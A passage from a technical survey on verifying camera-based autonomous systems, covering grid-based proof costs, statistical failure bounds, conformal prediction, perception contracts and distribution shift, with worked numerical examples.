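| Braking, greyscale | GAN from Cai and colleagues | 47 | 0.45 |
| Braking, greyscale | world model | 43 | 0.71 |
| Braking, colour | GAN from Cai and colleagues | 49 | 0.49 |
| Braking, colour | world model | 30 | 0.82 |

The new surrogates did better on every benchmark and used far fewer parameters in the braking cases. The colour comparison somewhat favours the world model, because it received the actual height of the sun for each frame, while the GAN's latents stayed at zero.

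The only result that leaves no cell undecided uses the surrogate with the lowest structural similarity in the table. Even the better colour surrogate is typically wrong by 30 grey levels per pixel. The vision transformers in the 2026 competition had to withstand changes of only one grey level, and the winning tool left many of those questions undecided. A surrogate that is off by 30 levels may still lead the controller to the same action as the real image would, since much of the error may be in the background, but a proof for the surrogate's images doesn't show this.

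Both sides of this comparison come from a simulator. *Data-Driven Modeling and Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems* (2023) criticises surrogate-based proofs for ignoring the difference between the model's images and real data. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their surrogate to the camera. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds the perception error statistically instead of modelling the images.

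### Beyond two state variables

The taxiing and braking benchmarks each have two state variables. Cai and colleagues warn that the time could grow exponentially with more. The greyscale result allows a rough estimate of how fast. At 1,043 GPU-hours for 10,000 cells, each cell took about six minutes on average. The table below is an original extrapolation that keeps this cost and the 100 divisions per variable:

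| State variables | Cells | GPU-hours | Time on 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,043 | 1 hour |
| 3 | 1 million | 100,000 | 4 days |
| 4 | 100 million | 10 million | 14 months |
| 6 | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 12,000 years |

Three variables would be expensive but possible for a large organisation. A drone's position and velocity in three dimensions already take six, which would be infeasible.

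Each cell could take more computation. Splitting a cell six ways along each variable gives 36 pieces with two variables, 216 with three and 46,656 with six. Images that depend on more variables would also vary more within each cell, which would loosen the bounds.

The uniform grid is the assumption most likely to be too pessimistic. In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues verified controllers that read the state directly, without a camera. Verification took half a second for a six-variable cruise-control system and 3.5 seconds for a six-variable attitude controller, but each run began from one limited set of starting states instead of a grid over the whole state space. A four-variable navigation problem took 865 seconds, so the number of variables was a poor guide to difficulty. The method failed on a 12-variable quadrotor.

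Geng and colleagues tested an adaptive grid with a camera surrogate and four variables. When a cell is undecided but probably doesn't contain both safe and unsafe states, their method tries halving it along each variable. It simulates a run from the centre of each half and chooses the cut for which the controller's actions differ most between the two halves. In a version of Cart Pole, this often meant cutting along the cart's speed, which doesn't show in the current image but changes where the cart appears in later ones.

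After 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, 8% of the starting region for Cart Pole remained undecided, compared with 22% when the method split cells along every variable each time. For a four-variable braking system, 56% remained undecided. Both starting regions were small, and the runs lasted only 20 steps. In the braking test, the car started between 6 and 8 m from the obstacle at about 6 m/s, whereas the two-variable benchmark covers every distance up to 60 m and every speed up to 30 m/s. Adaptive cells can clearly save a lot of work, but these tests don't show that they would make six variables manageable over a whole state space.

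### No recursive filter in the loop

None of these camera studies includes a Kalman filter or any other estimator that carries information from one frame to the next. The taxiing network estimates position and heading from each image alone. The braking network estimates distance the same way, and its controller receives the true speed. Geng and colleagues, like Estornell and colleagues, tested controllers that map images directly to actions.

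*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* comes closest. It combines the controller, the observation function and the estimator into a single system whose only outside input is the perception error. But its estimate, x̂ = q(o, e), uses only the current observation. Hamilton-Jacobi methods also compute on a grid over the state space, so the computation grows in the same way with each added variable.

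A recursive filter would add its own memory to the state that the verifier has to track. If the braking system used a Kalman filter to estimate distance and speed, the verifier would have to track both estimates as well as the true values, because the same true state can lead to different braking depending on the estimates. Verifying these four variables would take about 10 million GPU-hours at the rate above. If the filter accepts every reading, its covariance follows a fixed schedule and adds no variables. With a gate, the covariance depends on which readings the filter has rejected, and its three distinct entries bring the total to seven variables.

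The verifier could leave out some combinations, such as an estimate of 5 m when the car is 60 m away, if it first proved that they can't occur. A bound on the network's error in every state would supply part of that proof.

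## Guarantees from samples when proof is out of reach

At the rate of the braking study, verifying a camera-based braking system with a Kalman filter would take about 10 million GPU-hours. Simulating it 3,000 times would take far fewer. If every run is safe, the system could still fail, but we learn more than we would from a search that found no failures. As long as the runs are independent and come from the conditions in which the robot will work, they give a statistical upper bound on how often it fails.

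### Counting runs without a failure

If a system fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, that chance is about 5%, and it is smaller still for any higher p. A tester who sees 3,000 safe runs can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 0.1% or higher, at most one test of this size in 20 would end without a failure. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the general bound, which is roughly 3/n once n is large:

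| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 750 | 0.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3 million | 0.0001% |

Safety targets are often much stricter. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (2026) aims for a probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour. If each of the 3,000 runs lasts 24 seconds, like the longest tracks in the aerial study, they total 20 hours, and the failure rate could still be as high as about one every seven hours. Showing by testing alone that the target is met would take about 3 million hours without a failure, or 340 years with one robot.

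### Why the bound doesn't cover an attacker

The classifying network in the aerial tracker takes 1,764 pixel values as input. Suppose it misses a vehicle whenever the image changes by more than 5 units in one particular direction, and a tester tries random changes with a total size of 10 units. With so many dimensions, the component of a random change in any one direction is typically about 0.24 units (10/√1764). To find the failure, a random change would need a component more than 21 standard deviations from the mean, which has a probability below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

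All 3,000 tests would pass, and the tester would correctly conclude that random changes of this size cause a failure less than 0.1% of the time. But an attacker who follows the gradient could cause a failure with a change half as large. The bound doesn't cover this attack because it only limits how often failures occur when inputs are drawn at random.

Testing a network with attacks doesn't provide a general guarantee. If 3,000 attempts by one attack algorithm fail, they bound only that algorithm's success rate. On Cart Pole, two published attacks never succeeded with noise below 13%, although 1.6% was enough.

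### Conformal prediction

A failure count gives a yes-or-no result for each run, but a controller usually needs to know how large the error could be. Conformal prediction turns a sample of past errors into such a bound. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* gives the standard rule. Sort the N errors from smallest to largest, choose the share α of new errors that may exceed the bound, and take the error at position

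k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. A new error is then no larger than this one with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose a network has estimated the distance to a car in 19 images for which the true distance is known, and the three largest errors are 0.7, 0.9 and 1.6 m. For a 90% bound, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the bound is the 18th smallest error, 0.9 m. This works because a new error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, and 18 of those places are at or below the bound. If the network then estimates 14 m, the controller can assume that the car is between 13.1 and 14.9 m away.

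For a 95% bound, k is 19 and the bound rises to 1.6 m. For 99%, k is 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the method can't give a finite bound. It would need at least 99 images.

The errors must be exchangeable with the new one, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from the same conditions satisfy this. The errors don't have to follow a Gaussian or any other particular distribution.

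The 90% is also an average. If 80% of the images show nearby cars and the bound always holds for them, it could fail for half of the distant ones and still hold 90% of the time overall. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) addresses this by dividing the calibration data into categories and calculating a bound for each, which leaves less data per bound.

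### Scoring whole runs

Successive video frames aren't exchangeable with frames from other runs, because an error in one frame often persists into the next. A single-frame bound also isn't enough to cover a whole run. Even if errors were independent, a bound that holds with 90% probability for each frame would hold for every frame in only 12% of 20-frame runs.

One solution is to calculate a separate bound for each time step and divide the permitted 5% among the 20 steps. Each step then needs a 99.75% bound, which takes at least 399 calibration runs. Alternatively, the tester can record only the largest error in each run and apply the conformal rule to those values. Nineteen runs are then enough for a 95% bound on the whole run, though that bound is the largest error in any of the 19.

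*Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses the second approach on the error of the final state estimate. Errors within a run may depend on each other and on earlier events, as long as the runs are exchangeable. This suits a recursive filter well. The filter's memory complicates a closed-loop proof, but a tester who scores whole runs only has to compare the filter's output with the true states. These are needed for every calibration run and may be hard to measure outside a simulator.

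### A shield for a simulated taxiing aircraft

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) applied conformal prediction to a small robot that stood in for a taxiing aircraft. They divided its distance from the centre line into five bands and its heading into three, giving 15 states, and trained a network to recognise the state from a camera image. Conformal prediction replaces the network's single answer with a set of states meant to include the true one. A filter called a shield then permits an action only if it is safe enough in every state in the set.

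The researchers placed the robot at random positions in the Gazebo simulator and collected 5,500 images. They used 825 for calibration and another 825 to measure how often the network confused each state with others. From these rates they built a probability model and calculated what would happen over runs of up to 30 steps. They did not run any tests on hardware.

Raising the conformal level from 95% to 99% or 99.5% made the robot less likely to leave the taxiway, but it also made the sets larger, so the robot more often got stuck in a position where the shield permitted no action. Compared with a robot whose shield used only the network's single estimate, the robot was more likely to complete its run at 95% but less likely at the two higher levels.

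The guarantee is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract says the shield results in "local safety", but the body of the paper presents this as a goal, because the calibration images don't come from runs with the shield in place. Even if achieved, local safety would cover only one action at a time and assume perfect perception afterwards. The paper does prove a bound for whole runs, but only for a robot that always perceives its state correctly and never gets stuck. That bound is also loose. Even at the strictest setting, each action may carry a 10% risk, so the bound on the probability of failure over 30 steps is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%.

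The calculated results have two weaknesses. If the test images were spread evenly, there were 55 for each state, and an error that never appeared in 55 images could still occur about 5% of the time. The model also assumes that, given the true state, the network's errors are independent from step to step. But a shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause another in the next, and repeated errors are more dangerous than isolated ones.

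### Perception contracts

A perception contract separates what a designer can prove from what has to be measured. For each true state x, it lists the outputs M(x) that the network is allowed to produce. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, state two conditions for a region R of safe states:

- **Conformance:** in every state in R, and in every environment considered, the network's output is in M(x).
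- **Correctness:** from every state in R, the controller's response to any output in M(x) keeps the system in R.

For example, suppose a robot is p metres from the centre line of a road and must stay within 2 m of it. At each step, the controller corrects half of the estimated offset. If the estimate is wrong by e, the new offset is

p′ = p − 0.5(p + e) = 0.5p − 0.5e

The robot stays within 2 m as long as |e| is at most 4 − |p|. The network can therefore be wrong by up to 4 m on the centre line but only 2 m at the edge. This algebra proves correctness for every position without a surrogate for the camera.

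Conformance is the hard part to establish. A network verifier could prove it for a limited set of images, but for real camera images the evidence usually has to come from samples. If calibration shows that the network meets the contract throughout a run with probability at least 95%, then at least 95% of runs are safe. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification* proves a more general form of this result, with a separate error bound for each region of the state space. It divides the permitted failure probability among the regions and gives more to those with large errors, which tightens their bounds.

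The argument could be circular, because the contract only has to hold in states the system can reach, and finding those states seems to require the contract. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of automatic landing, starts from a very rough overestimate of the reachable states and then uses the contract to prove much stronger requirements.

### Using a contract while the robot is moving

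A moving robot has the network's output but not the true state, so it needs the contract in reverse, one that maps each output to the possible states. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a network to predict these states for a real quadcopter landing on a pad. On test data, the predicted region excluded the pad's true position less than 0.2% of the time. The quadcopter landed safely with the contract, while a controller without it failed. However, the position estimates came from a printed marker and conventional vision software, not from a neural network, and a motion-capture system supplied the quadcopter's own position.

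Miao and colleagues tested a similar idea on simulated cars that had to stay in lane behind another vehicle. They collected 5,000 pairs of true states and network outputs from three hours of driving in 20 weather settings. They used these pairs to train a network that returns a range of possible states for each output, and the controller acts on the riskiest state in that range. If the car ahead could be 9 to 12 m away, the controller brakes as if the distance were 9 m.

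The test covered 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. All were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe with the actual networks. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average than runs with perfect perception, so the correction wasn't very conservative.

The study's safety theorem requires the true state to be in the predicted range every time. On test data, the true state fell in that range 91.2% of the time, so the theorem doesn't apply, and the study offers no statistical bound instead. The 12 remaining failures all involved a true state outside the range. Nine of them occurred with the same steering controller. The correction rescued that controller in only six of 15 cases, but rescued another in all 15. One possible reason is that the controllers took the car into different states, some of them rare in the training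 data.

### Planning around the perception error

*VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) fits a bound on the perception error that varies with the robot's state, then plans a path and a controller together. It calculates a tube around the path, a band that should contain the robot as long as every error stays within its bound. Since errors are larger in some places, the planner can choose a route where the camera works well. In a simulated car park with a partly blocked overhead view, the car drove around the blocked area.

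The bound needs little data. With 50 calibration points, it covered 91.4% of the errors at 500 random test states, and with 500 points it covered 99%. Over 50 runs from each of 15 starting positions, the car reached its goal in 98.5% of runs and broke a constraint in 1.6%, compared with 6.5% for a planner that ignored perception error while choosing its route. In a simulated quadcopter test, both planners succeeded every time, so that test doesn't show that the extra caution was necessary.

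The safety theorem again requires the error bound to always hold. If 1% of errors exceed it, independently of one another, about a quarter of 30-step runs will contain at least one such error. Constraints were broken far less often than that, which suggests that most of these errors do no harm, probably because the tube allows for the worst error at every step. The theorem also includes the error from approximating the robot's motion as linear, but the implementation leaves it out. Leeman and colleagues justify this by reporting that the tubes satisfied the constraints 100% of the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.6% for the car.

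They also tested a real TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in an office, and it avoided the furniture in all three runs. This is a useful demonstration, but it only bounds the failure rate below 63%.

### When the field differs from the sample

These guarantees can fail because a robot in use will see images unlike those in the sample, and because successive frames aren't independent. Scoring whole runs deals with the dependence between frames, but the runs may also depend on each other. For example, fifty runs filmed on one sunny afternoon are little evidence of how the robot will perform in rain. The 750 quadcopter runs had no failures, which would bound the failure rate at 0.4% if the runs were independent. But they began from only 15 positions, and if the outcome depends mostly on the starting position, the bound is closer to 18%.

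The safety method can also change the data. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how a designer measures errors with one controller and adds a safety margin based on them, which creates a different controller that meets different situations. In the distance example, the bound always held for nearby cars and half the time for distant ones. If the more cautious robot stays farther from other cars, and the share of its images showing distant cars rises from a fifth to half, coverage falls from 90% to 75% although the network hasn't changed.

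*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) measured this effect on data from a physical robot. As the researchers shifted the mix of situations, the coverage of a nominal 90% bound fell from 90.2% to 55.0%. Giving more weight to calibration data that resembled the new situations restored coverage to 90.9% but made the bounds about 8% wider on average. However, choosing the weights requires knowing which situations the new controller will meet, and a designer who hasn't yet run it doesn't know that. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) instead updates the controller in stages and adds an allowance at each stage for how much the errors could change.

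Another option is to estimate the network's error rates separately for each state, since these don't depend on how often the robot visits it. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) calculates an interval for each rate and tracks every belief about the robot's state that is consistent with the intervals. In its worked example, the robot starts with a 40% to 60% chance of being in state 1, and after the next image the chance is between 54% and 87%. A shield that requires 60% certainty then blocks any action that is safe only in state 1, because the chance of being there could be as low as 54%.

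This gives a guarantee over a limited number of steps, provided that the true rates lie within the intervals, but it needs a lot of data. With 15 states and 15 possible outputs, there are 225 rates. If 3,000 images are spread evenly over the states, and all the intervals must hold together with 95% confidence, the formula allows a rate of up to 4.5% for an error that never occurred in the sample. The sound version of the method was also too slow for the largest of the four test systems.

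Weighting and separate rates assume that the network keeps making the same errors in a given state. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) states this assumption. Fog breaks it, because the network may then misjudge a distance that it used to estimate well. Scarbro and Mangal's intervals account for the limited sample size, but they aren't designed to contain the error rates in weather that the sample didn't include.

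Miao and colleagues rely on experts to list the environmental factors that matter, which leaves out any factor the experts don't think of. Leeman and colleagues suggest recalibrating the error bound in each new environment, and their results with 50 points indicate this could be quick. But someone has to notice that the environment has changed and measure the true states again. A monitor like the aerial tracker's wouldn't help with noticing the change, since it misses wrong readings that the filter accepts.
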